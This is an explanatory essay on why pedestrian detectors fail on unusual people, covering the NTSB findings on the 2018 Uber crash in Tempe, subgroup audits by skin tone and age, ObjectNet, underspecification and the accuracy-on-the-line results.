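The NTSB is not entirely consistent about the reason. In its account of the recorded data, it says the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, has almost the same wording. Taken literally, this means her location determined her class. But in its later analysis, the NTSB says the system could detect and identify pedestrians and lacked only the goal of crossing. The rule about measured speeds also makes sense only if the software could classify people as pedestrians away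 from a crosswalk. Her location therefore probably affected her predicted path rather than her class.

Press coverage made a stronger claim. Fink (2019), in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Couldn’t Detect People Outside of Crosswalks*, quoted a news report that the software "was not designed to detect pedestrians outside of a crosswalk". That claim confuses detecting a person with predicting where the person will go.

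Some engineers asked why the class mattered so much. Driscoll (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a system safety mailing list, argued that a car needs to distinguish only between objects that are dangerous to hit and light things such as snow or plastic bags. But classes also help a car anticipate movement that hasn't started, since a person standing at the kerb, unlike a lamppost, may step out. The woman in Tempe was already moving, however, so the objection is a good one in her case.

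### Why the car did not brake

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber's one-second delay then suppressed braking. The operator received no alert when the suppression began. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the crash was already unavoidable. The car was designed to brake as hard as permitted only if that could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

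The car was traveling at 39 mph just before it hit her. It had slowed from 44 mph only because it was due to turn right at the next intersection.

Removing the one-second suppression alone would have made the crash somewhat less severe, but preventing it required an earlier prediction or a different braking system. Uber capped the car's deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which deceleration could increase at 5 metres per second cubed. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the woman when the emergency began. If it had started to brake at once within both limits, a rough calculation gives an impact speed of between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later raised the second limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have lowered the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

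The Volvo came with an automatic braking system that had its own pedestrian detection. Uber's setup switched it off whenever the automated driving system was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research supports its results. In that test, which used the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, the factory system either avoided the dummy or slowed the car considerably.

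### What the NTSB named as the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone, which was streaming a television show, distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the driving time, including most of the last six seconds, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

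It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by failing to assess safety risks adequately, oversee its operators effectively, or take adequate measures against the complacency that comes from watching a machine that rarely fails. Uber had stopped putting a second person in its test cars about five months before the crash, and it rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing the operators. Further contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

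The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the foreseeable risks of its system's limitations, including the system's inability to classify the woman correctly and predict her path. This finding is separate from the statement of probable cause, which does not mention classification by name. The NTSB expected a developmental system to make such errors and criticised Uber mainly for having so few safeguards to catch them.

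### Was there a gap in the training data?

These passages describe rules, written by engineers, for treating an object according to its class. They explain why misclassification was so harmful, but not what caused it. The NTSB mentions in general terms that developers of automated driving rely on machine learning, and it calls identifying objects a challenging task for any such system. Neither its final report nor the *Vehicle Automation Report* traces the misclassification to training data. Neither gives the number of people pushing bicycles in Uber's data or describes how annotators had labelled them.

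A gap in the training examples is one plausible explanation for the changing classifications. If the examples included few people pushing bicycles at night, they may not have determined how to classify such a person, and the system's classification might then keep changing. Other causes could produce the same pattern.

Distance is one possible explanation for the classification errors. The lidar first detected the woman at about 325 feet, and the NTSB gives its range only as over 328 feet. Few laser pulses return from a person that far away, so "other" was a reasonable first classification. Distance explains the later errors less well, because she was within about 160 feet when the system changed her classification to "bicycle".

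Uber's labels may also have contributed to the crash. Cityscapes labels someone pushing a bicycle as a person, but a company could reasonably put the same person in a class for bicyclists. If Uber did so, "bicycle" was correct under its own labels, and only the assumption that bicycles follow the lane was wrong. More examples with the same labels would then have made the system more confident in a class that led it to predict the wrong path.

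Lidar produced the classifications in the last five seconds before impact, so a shortage of training photographs in particular would explain little. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact.

To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to examine the training data, or retrain the old classifier with more examples of people pushing bicycles and no other changes, then run it on the data recorded in the crash.

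### The rerun on new software

Uber did run the crash again, but on software that differed in many ways. Before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had made several changes:

- The software keeps an object's earlier positions even if its class changes.
- It can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppresses braking in an emergency, and it brakes hard even if this can only reduce the force of a crash.
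- Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking stay on while the ADS is driving.

At the NTSB's request, Uber simulated the crash with a version of its software from September 2018 to estimate what difference the changes would have made. In the simulation, the system classified the woman as a pedestrian from about 290 feet away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross, began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, and avoided her.

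This is good evidence that the sensors had recorded enough to prevent the crash, but weaker evidence about why the old software failed. None of the listed changes was aimed at the classifier, yet the new version classified the pedestrian correctly. The NTSB says the version in the simulation included the listed changes "as well as other changes", but does not describe the others. Uber had also altered how the software combined data from different sensors. Any of these changes could have corrected the classification, and so could new training data. Uber's engineers also knew the details of the crash before they ran the simulation, so success in this one case is little evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians correctly.

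Uber reported that removing the suppression had not led to more false alarms. At the time, it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result does not show whether the original concern was justified at 45 mph.

### Which tests could have found the fault earlier

Uber had not corrected the fault by the time of the crash, although its fleet had completed that loop about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode, none of which involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. But an operator who takes over in time also prevents the crash that would have revealed the error, so the absence of such crashes is evidence about the car and the operator together.

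Testing the classifier on held-out data would probably not have been enough either, even if the data had included many people pushing bicycles. Such tests usually score each moment separately, but the harm in Tempe came from changes in classification between moments. If a classifier updates ten times a second and each update has an independent 5% chance of changing an object's class, the object keeps its class, and therefore its tracking history, for a full second only about 60% of the time.

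Reviewing the design would have revealed more, because anyone who read the rules for predicting paths could have asked what happens to a moving object whose class keeps changing, or to a pedestrian who crosses between intersections. Uber already knew that people cross there. In the second week of training, its operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which crossed outside crosswalks. The NTSB thought Uber should have anticipated this risk when testing in a city.

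Engineers could also have tested the path rules without any rare pedestrians by taking a recording of an ordinary person crossing the road, switching the person's class at random, and checking whether the software still predicted the crossing. The old software would very likely have failed this stress test, which is a test on inputs that differ from the training data in a known way. To design it, engineers would have needed to suspect that classes may be unstable, but not to guess which people would make them so.

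Uber could have run a test like Thatcham's on its own system before March 2018, but the engineers would probably have had to give the dummy a bicycle to see the failure. With an ordinary dummy, the software might have settled on "pedestrian", measured the dummy's speed, predicted the crossing and braked. The engineers could then have concluded that the car handled people crossing away from crosswalks.

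## The first counts of who is missed, 2019

In 2019, two studies compared how well detectors found different groups of people, whereas a test using a dummy with a bicycle covers only one kind of pedestrian that someone has already thought of. The researchers added labels for skin tone, age or gender to pictures in which annotators had already boxed the pedestrians, then scored published detectors on each group separately. They had no access to the systems in cars on the road and few pictures of the people they were most concerned about.

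### Skin tone in street pictures

Wilson and colleagues used BDD100K, a set of driving pictures from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its labels don't include skin tone, so the researchers added it. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which predicts how easily skin burns in sunlight, and divided its six types into a lighter group (1 to 3) and a darker group (4 to 6).

The researchers first tried to label people who appeared at any size in the pictures, but even the same annotator often gave the same person different labels on different occasions, mainly because so many of the cropped pictures were tiny. They then kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, for example 70 pixels wide and 143 high. Three online workers looked at each of the 4,979 such people in the training pictures, and a label counted if two of them agreed. This gave 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned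 people, with the other 29% lacking a usable label. The researchers themselves labelled the 487 people in the validation set, which served as the held-out test, and placed 387 in the lighter group and 100 in the darker one.

They reported average precision, not miss rates. Average precision combines, over all confidence thresholds, the share of labelled people that a detector finds and the share of its boxes that match a person, so false alarms can lower the score as well as misses. The table gives the averages for eight versions of two common detectors, all trained on MS COCO, a set of everyday photographs.

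| Test pictures | Lighter, 50% overlap | Darker, 50% overlap | Lighter, 75% overlap | Darker, 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 92.0% | 91.4% | 67.1% | 55.9% |
| Validation set, partly hidden people removed | 94.9% | 94.8% | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Training set | 90.7% | 93.2% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| Training set, partly hidden people removed | 94.6% | 95.1% | 68.6% | 65.1% |

On the validation set, the gap was 11.2 percentage points when a box had to overlap the labelled one by 75%. A box of the right size fails that test if it is shifted sideways by more than a seventh of its width. At the usual 50%, the gap was 0.6 points, and two of the eight detectors scored higher on darker-skinned people. The detectors thus seem to have found both groups about equally often but placed their boxes less precisely around darker-skinned people. Imprecise boxes could still matter in a car, because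 later software may use them to estimate where a person is.

Part of the gap could come from labelling differences. Boxes in BDD100K often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, while those in MS COCO generally don't, so a box that is correct by one dataset's standard can be wrong by the other's. But a detector trained on BDD100K also had a gap at 75% overlap, scoring 59.8% on lighter-skinned people and 53.5% on darker-skinned people.

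### Four possible explanations

One possible explanation is chance. Wilson and colleagues estimate how far a score may be from its true value with this formula, where n is the number of people in the group, k the number of models tested, and δ the accepted risk of being wrong:

margin = ± √(ln(k/δ) / n)

For one model and a 5% risk, the margin is about 17 points for the 100 darker-skinned people and 9 points for the 387 lighter-skinned people. To confirm a true gap of 5 points, the researchers say they would need about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people, and they knew of no academic driving dataset with that many people at a sufficient size. The formula is cautious, but the researchers themselves raised the serious objection that they had too few examples.

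The researchers answered partly by showing that the gap persisted across models, learning rates and stages of training. They also used the larger training set as a second test, which was fair for detectors trained only on MS COCO. With everyone included, the gap disappeared at 75% overlap, and at 50% the detectors did better on darker-skinned people. The researchers concluded that either the first result was a sampling error or the two sets of pictures differed considerably.

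They then looked at a second explanation, that people in one group were more often partly hidden. After they removed partly hidden people from the training set, a gap of 3.5 points appeared at 75% overlap. A likely reason is that hidden people had lowered the lighter-skinned group's score slightly more, since this step removed 32% of the lighter-skinned people and 28% of the darker-skinned ones. On the validation set, removing hidden people widened the gap to 12.5 points. However, the researchers say they decided to separate out hidden people because of the unexpected result on the training set, and a gap that appears only after such a choice is weaker evidence than one they had predicted.

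The third explanation for the gap was darkness. By day, the detector trained on BDD100K still scored 63.9% on lighter-skinned people and 58.4% on darker-skinned people at 75% overlap, so night pictures alone don't explain the gap. At night it scored higher on darker-skinned people (53.2%) than on lighter-skinned people (41.7%), but the night pictures included only 15 darker-skinned people.

Finally, the training loss may have favoured the larger group. The researchers retrained the detector several times, multiplying the loss on darker-skinned people by 2, 3, 5 or 10. With a factor of 3, the score at 75% overlap rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people, so the gap shrank only from 6.3 points to 5.1. Both groups may have improved because everyone given extra weight was large in the picture, as was everyone in the test, and the change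 could have taught the detector more about large figures in general. *Research Reveals Possibly Fatal Consequences of Algorithmic Bias*, a news article from the researchers' own university, Georgia Tech, says the team was able to "correct for the inequity" in this way. The researchers claim only that it can partly reduce the disparity.

### From average precision to crashes

Axios' *How human bias seeps into autonomous vehicles' AI* (2019) turned these scores into a claim about crashes, reporting that a study suggested black people were more likely to be hit by an automated vehicle. Georgia Tech wrote that the models were nearly 5% less likely to detect darker-skinned pedestrians. That figure probably comes from the average precision over ten overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, which was 59.2% for lighter-skinned people and 54.6% for darker-skinned people. This gap of 4.6 percentage points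 is a difference in average precision, not in the chance of being detected or hit.

Critics also objected that the researchers had not tested any detector in use on the road. The researchers replied that companies don't publish their models or training data. Jamie Morgenstern, one of the researchers, said that vision systems with a similar structure "should be looked at more closely", according to The Washington Times (2019). This is a reasonable argument for testing the companies' systems, but it doesn't show how they would perform.

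### About 41 children

Brandão measured misses using results that the Caltech Pedestrian Detection Benchmark, a public comparison of detectors, had already published. These were the output of 33 methods on the test pictures of the INRIA Person Dataset, which show people in streets and other urban scenes. Brandão marked each labelled person as child or adult and as male or female. Of the 589 boxes, 37% showed females and 7%, or about 41, showed children.

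Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 best. The gap averaged 4 percentage points over all methods and 7 points over the best 24. Those 24 missed children 1.4 times as often as adults on average. A 7-point gap and a ratio of 1.4 would fit miss rates of roughly 17% for adults and 24% for children. The methods also missed women and girls more often than men and boys, by 1 point on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

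The ratio of miss rates for children and adults can by itself mislead engineers choosing between detectors. The best method overall missed children almost twice as often as adults, but it found more children than the second-best method.

Children are smaller than adults, and detectors generally do worse on small figures. To separate the effect of size from that of age, Brandão used only the benchmark's "reasonable" subset. This leaves out the smallest figures, but a child still fills a smaller box than an adult at the same distance. A stricter control would compare children with adults whose boxes are equally tall. So Brandão does not decide whether the detectors adapted to training data dominated by adults or whether children are harder to detect because they are small and often run, play or bend down.

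With so few children, the estimate for any single detector is very uncertain. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 41 children, or 24%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 39%. If the same detector misses 17% of the 548 adults, the interval for adults is about 14% to 20%. The estimated gap is 7 percentage points, plus or minus about 13. Each child accounts for 2.4 points, so three difficult photographs could produce the whole gap. With the same two miss rates, a researcher would need about 180 children for the interval around the gap to exclude zero.

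Using 33 detectors does not solve this, because all of them were tested on the same children. Brandão's statistical test gave a p-value of 0.043 for age, but it treated the detectors as the sample. It therefore addresses whether methods like these do worse on these particular children, not whether they would do worse on others. Wilson and colleagues' results have the same limitation, because they tested all eight detectors on the same 100 darker-skinned people.

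The methods were also already old in 2019. Only two of the 33 are listed as deep networks, and most of the others used hand-designed visual features. Brandão acknowledges that the pictures did not come from driving, that one person did all the labelling, and that cars often use lidar. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) later supported the result, finding that the miss rate of eight newer detectors was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults.

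### Ordinary objects in odd positions

Besides skin tone and age, a person's pose or location may be unusual. The best evidence from 2019 on the effects of pose and location comes from household objects. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) observed in *ObjectNet* that online photo collections mostly contain pictures that people wanted to share, so a chair usually stands upright in a room where chairs belong. A model can then do well by learning the usual position and background along with the object.

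To break this link, they paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes. An app randomly assigned each worker an object, one of four rooms to put it in, one of three viewpoints to photograph it from, and one of 50 rotations, which an animated block on the phone's screen demonstrated. The workers sent in 95,824 pictures, and the researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object. The researchers preferred real photographs because they considered computer-rendered poses much easier for models.

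They then tested six classifiers from 2012 to 2018, which label a picture without marking where the object is. All six had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. On the 113 kinds of object that the two collections share, accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on the new pictures. The newer classifiers did better than the older ones on both collections, but the gap in accuracy remained large.

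Some of the drop had causes other than odd positions. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, pointed out that the classifiers had to label whole scenes, which often contained other objects. He drew boxes around the intended objects in 18,574 pictures and ran six classifiers on the cropped images. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole pictures, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. Because his scores on whole pictures were lower than the original ones, Borji estimated that cropping would recover only 10 to 15 points of the published drop. Even on the most generous assumption, a gap of at least 15 points remained. A few of the pictures had wrong labels or were very hard for people too, although people named about 95% of the objects in a pilot study by Barbu and colleagues.

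These scores describe classifiers from before 2019, and today's general models are far more capable. *AdaLoop* (2026) compares newer models on 24 other visual tasks, such as matching shapes, completing jigsaws and imagining folded paper. GPT-6 Astra answered 92.6% of the standard questions correctly and 80.6% of those drawn from a different distribution. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. The second set may be harder, so these drops are not direct evidence of a weakness on unfamiliar inputs, and they can't be converted into a score on photographs of household objects.

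ObjectNet provides only indirect evidence about pedestrians, because it excludes people for privacy reasons. It does support the worry that a model that recognises someone walking may fail on the same person lying in the road. Its design is also a useful way to build a stress test, because four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations give 600 combinations without anyone having to guess in advance which will cause trouble. But with only about 160 pictures of each kind of object, most combinations are missing for any given kind. The researchers also had to choose what to vary, and they did not systematically vary lighting or colour.

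### A wheelchair moving backwards

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Canada, tells an often-repeated story about a way of moving that few people would think to include in a test. In *The Three Dimensions of Inclusive Design* (2018), she recalls preparing a workshop on automated vehicles for Ontario's transport ministry and having the chance to try out machine learning models meant to guide such vehicles at intersections. She gave the models a three-dimensional recording of a friend who has cerebral palsy and pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet, often erratically, and the simulated vehicles would have run the friend over.

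The developers suggested that Treviranus come back after they had trained the models on data from intersections with more wheelchair traffic. When she did, she writes, the simulated vehicle made the same decision "but with greater confidence". In *We Count*, a talk given during the COVID-19 pandemic, she dates the first test to 2015. She attributes the result to the added data, which she says had given the models confidence that people in wheelchairs move forward.

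This is testimony rather than an experiment. Treviranus does not name the models or their developers, and she gives no number of trials or confidence scores, so nobody can repeat the test from her description. Her earlier article, *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (Treviranus, 2017), describes a friend called Adam who moves in the same way. It predicts that machines are unlikely to understand him better than people do, but mentions no test. Adam may be a different person, or the same person under a changed name. There is no record of the test from the time, though the article's omission does not prove that it never took place.

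Retellings have made the story more definite. DREDF, a disability rights organisation, calls the evidence anecdotal, but its *addressing disability and ableist bias in avs* says the system "failed to recognize her as a person". Treviranus wrote that the vehicles did not "recognise or accurately predict her path", which fits an error in predicting movement at least as well as a failure of detection. Treviranus's later explanation also concerns movement. A system can detect something and still mispredict where it is going, as happened in the Tempe crash.

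The mechanism Treviranus suggests is plausible even without a record of the test. If every wheelchair in the training data moves in the direction its user faces, each new example makes that rule look more reliable. Engineers who count wheelchairs would think the gap was closing, even though the data still contained nobody who moves backwards. Treviranus accepts that developers could fix this case by training on it, but she worries about the many other exceptions, especially since people who prepare data may delete unusual records as noise.

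### What an audit by named subgroup can find

The two pedestrian studies compared groups by a labelled property. With enough examples, this method can reveal a serious weakness before anyone installs the detector in a car, and it doesn't require access to the detector's training data. Labelling is useful even when a group is too small to score, because the low count shows a possible coverage gap.

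But someone has to think of the property first, and annotators have to be able to see it. Wilson and colleagues could not label skin tone reliably for distant people, so they could not tell whether detectors miss distant people of one group more often. Nobody in either study labelled which people were in wheelchairs, had luggage or were lying down, and a detector could have missed all of them without changing the comparisons much.

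Each added property also makes the groups smaller. Ten yes-or-no properties define 1,024 combinations, more than twice the number of people in the validation set that Wilson and colleagues labelled. When they split people by only two properties, skin tone and day or night, one of the four groups had just 15 people. An auditor who checks each property separately keeps the groups larger but may miss a failure that occurs only when properties combine, such as with children at night.

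The miss rate for a named group can also hide failures on a smaller group within it, just as an overall miss rate can. If a detector misses 5% of wheelchair users, and 2% of wheelchair users move backwards, it could miss everyone who moves backwards. Treviranus argues more broadly that comparisons between groups with clear boundaries fail disabled people, because all that disabled people have in common in the data is their distance from the average. This goes too far for wheelchairs, which annotators can see and count, but it is more convincing about the differences among the people who use them.

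She proposed letting other people choose the cases. In her 2017 article she announced a competition, due to begin that October, in which universities and colleges would write secret tests based on unusual situations and developers would try to pass them. Someone who travels backwards through traffic every day knows about a case that an engineer may never have seen. Such tests can add cases to check, but only those that somebody knows about and submits.

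## Equally accurate models that disagree on rare inputs, since 2020

Copies of the same detector, trained separately, may score alike on a held-out test and still give different results for an unusual person. Comparing them can therefore point to unusual cases that nobody has thought to test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for such disagreement in image recognition, medicine and language processing, and found it in every application they examined.

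A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out score. Similarly, an equation such as x + y = 10 has countless solutions. Many rules fit the training examples and so remain in Mitchell's version space, and a held-out test from the same source eliminates few of them. If the remaining models differ on other kinds of input, the finished system's behaviour on those inputs depends on details of training that nobody chose with those inputs in mind.

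### A number that training never sets

An invented detector with only two features shows how this can happen. Let a be 1 if a head and shoulders are visible and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if walking legs are visible and 0 if not. The detector computes

score = w × a + (1 − w) × b

and marks a pedestrian if the score is above 0.5. Training is supposed to find w, a number between 0 and 1. Every pedestrian in the training pictures is walking and fully visible, and the background has neither feature.

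| What the picture shows | a | b | Score | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Wheelchair user | 1 | 0 | w | No |
| Walker carrying a box that hides head and shoulders | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | No |

Ordinary pedestrians score 1 and background scores 0 for any value of w, so the detector perfectly fits the training pictures and any held-out test from the same source. But it detects wheelchair users only if w is above 0.5.

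Writing the formula in another way shows why more training would not help:

score = b + w × (a − b)

The value of w matters only where a and b differ, which never happens in the training pictures. Changing w doesn't change the loss, so training leaves w at its random starting value. If that value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, half of all training runs produce a detector that finds every wheelchair user, and the rest produce one that misses them all.

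A single labelled picture of a wheelchair user would fix w at 1, because no other value gives that person a score of 1. But the detector would then miss everyone whose head and shoulders are behind a box, and half of the earlier detectors would have found these people. A real network has millions of weights and can learn that either feature is enough, but only with examples or a suitable bias.

### Fifty copies of one network

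D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in real networks by training the same model many times and changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. They checked that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, then ran stress tests on them. A wide spread in stress-test scores suggests underspecification if the held-out scores don't predict it and sampling noise doesn't explain it.

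For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, all starting from one network already trained on a much larger set of pictures. The stress tests used ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions, and ImageNet pictures degraded by software. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

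| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on the held-out test, and the held-out scores gave little indication of which copies would do well. All the copies were far less accurate on pixelated pictures, by 56 percentage points on average. Underspecification explains the differences between the copies, but not this much larger shared drop.

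Copies of a model can have nearly the same average accuracy on ObjectNet and still label individual pictures differently. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of the ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. For BiT, the figures were 25% and 9%. Some of these disagreements are between two wrong labels, so the figures overstate how often one copy is right and the other wrong.

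In the retinal experiment, D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease and tested them on pictures from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on that camera than on the standard test. Smaller tests give noisier scores, and the new camera supplied only 287 pictures, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test suggested that noise alone was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities of disease on each of the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. A company that fits a new camera to its cars could face the same problem, even if the pedestrians are ordinary.

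The evidence from skin pictures is weaker. Ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than over the whole test. The researchers shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much of this could be noise. Only type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, with 798 pictures, stood out (p = 0.03). Types II, III and V did not, though type V had only 109 pictures. With four comparisons, there is about an 11% chance of at least one p-value that low by luck, and the researchers call the result exploratory.

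If such differences are real, the results of auditing one model don't apply to another trained with the same data and code. An auditor could find equal accuracy across skin types in the first model and a gap in the second. A company would therefore have to repeat its subgroup tests each time it retrains its detector, even if the overall score hasn't changed.

None of these models was a pedestrian detector, so the sizes of the spreads don't carry over to pedestrian detection. The spreads probably understate the general problem, though. D'Amour and colleagues point out that they mostly changed only the random seed, while engineers also make other choices, such as the learning rate, that may affect how a model handles rare inputs.

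### When the data favour the wrong feature

In the two-feature example, both features fit the training data equally well, but training data can also fit the wrong feature better. Suppose the pictures include bus-stop posters showing a face and shoulders, which annotators have correctly left as background. A poster has a = 1 and b = 0, the same as a wheelchair user, so both score w. Training then pushes w towards 0, and every copy misses wheelchair users, whatever its seed.

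In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule a "shortcut" if it does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, a network that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model that learned to rely on ink marks that doctors had drawn around skin lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that the picture doesn't show, in which case a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on the held-out test.

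Shortcut learning overlaps with underspecification. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels each separated the training pictures perfectly, so the data did not favour any of them. The network learned to use position, which the design of a convolutional network would have prevented.

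Retraining with new seeds helps distinguish the two problems. If a failure appears in some copies but not others, the training data do not determine the correct answer. If it appears in all of them, the cause may be the data, the labels or a bias built into the network. D'Amour and colleagues found that the seed can also affect how much a model relies on a known shortcut. They trained 100 versions of a language model that judges how similar two sentences are, all with nearly equal accuracy. In some versions, the association between jobs and gender had a correlation of 0.7 with US employment figures, while in others the correlation was only 0.3.

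The remedies also differ. When several detectors fit the data equally well, engineers can add a requirement, such as finding wheelchair users, without lowering the held-out score. But in the example with posters, any detector with w high enough to find wheelchair users also marks the posters as pedestrians. Engineers would have to accept those false alarms or give the detector another feature, such as wheels.

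### Why ordinary accuracy is often a good guide

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that a model's accuracy on a held-out test is often an excellent guide to its accuracy on data from a different source. The team trained more than 3,000 models of many types and compared the two accuracies for each. On many pairs of datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a line. We would not expect this if chance had a large effect on what models do with new data.

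The line is straight only after a probit transformation, which replaces each percentage with the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies. Thus 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If Φ⁻¹ stands for this transformation, the relationship is

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + offset

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimated a line relating models' accuracy on ImageNet to their accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a test set built by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. The line had a slope of 0.946 and an offset of −0.309, so a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet should score about 64% on ImageNet-V2, and one with 86% should score about 76%. In tests by Miller and colleagues, a line explained 99.6% of the variation between 219 models on ImageNet-V2 and 98.4% of the variation between 162 models on satellite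 pictures from later years. Changing the amount of training data, the training time or the network's settings moved models along the line but seldom off it.

These results are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues, partly because the models in Miller's study ranged from poor to excellent, while D'Amour and colleagues deliberately kept ordinary accuracy constant. In their figures, BiT scored 26 percentage points higher than ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, but the copies of each differed by only a fraction of a point. Ordinary accuracy is good evidence that BiT will do better than ResNet-50 on unfamiliar pictures, but engineers can't use it to choose among copies of BiT.

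The line also describes averages. If wheelchair users are as rare in the new data as in the old, a model can miss all of them and stay on the line, just as a model with a low overall miss rate can have a high miss rate in a small subgroup.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of when to expect a line. They consider two classes of points in a space with many dimensions, and move the centres of the classes in a random direction. With so many dimensions, that direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one direction a given linear classifier uses. The shift then affects all classifiers in a similar way, and departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

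A change that isn't random can break this pattern. In the two-feature example, going from ordinary pedestrians to wheelchair users changes b but not a, and the copies differ on this kind of change. They all have 100% accuracy on ordinary inputs, but each copy detects either all wheelchair users or none.

### Where the correlation breaks

The clearest exception in Miller's study is tumour recognition in tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data, where staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on these samples. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and starting from a network trained on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Heavily altering the training pictures, a common way to make models less sensitive to such differences, did reduce the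 spread.

A strong overall correlation can also hide large groups where the relationship is reversed. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, compared 1,800 models on chest X-rays from a new source. Over all 71,433 X-rays, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the new data had a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on the subset. In a set of wildlife pictures, a subset with the same kind of reversal included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the pictures outside it showed animals in the centre of the frame in daylight.

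A program found these subsets by searching for the lowest correlation, so it may have merely exploited noise. The researchers partly addressed this concern by checking the result on models they had not used in the search. They also found that random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. Still, such subsets don't show that any particular group of people will have the reversed pattern, and in one collection of drawings and photographs the subset was only 6% of the data. The paper's first version described the overall correlation as "often" an artefact of averaging, but the version Salaudeen and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference says only that it "can be" one.

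*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make models with better ordinary accuracy do worse on new data. This could matter for pedestrian detectors because driving datasets have many missing boxes, but the mathematical proof covers only simple linear models.

Engineers who choose a model by its ordinary accuracy can pass over the models that do best on new data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) warned of this and collected several earlier cases in which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on new data, including some that the original researchers had not highlighted. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways and found that more accurate versions were better at recognising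 unfamiliar inputs only up to the accuracy of the standard version, about 76%.

### Looking where the models disagree

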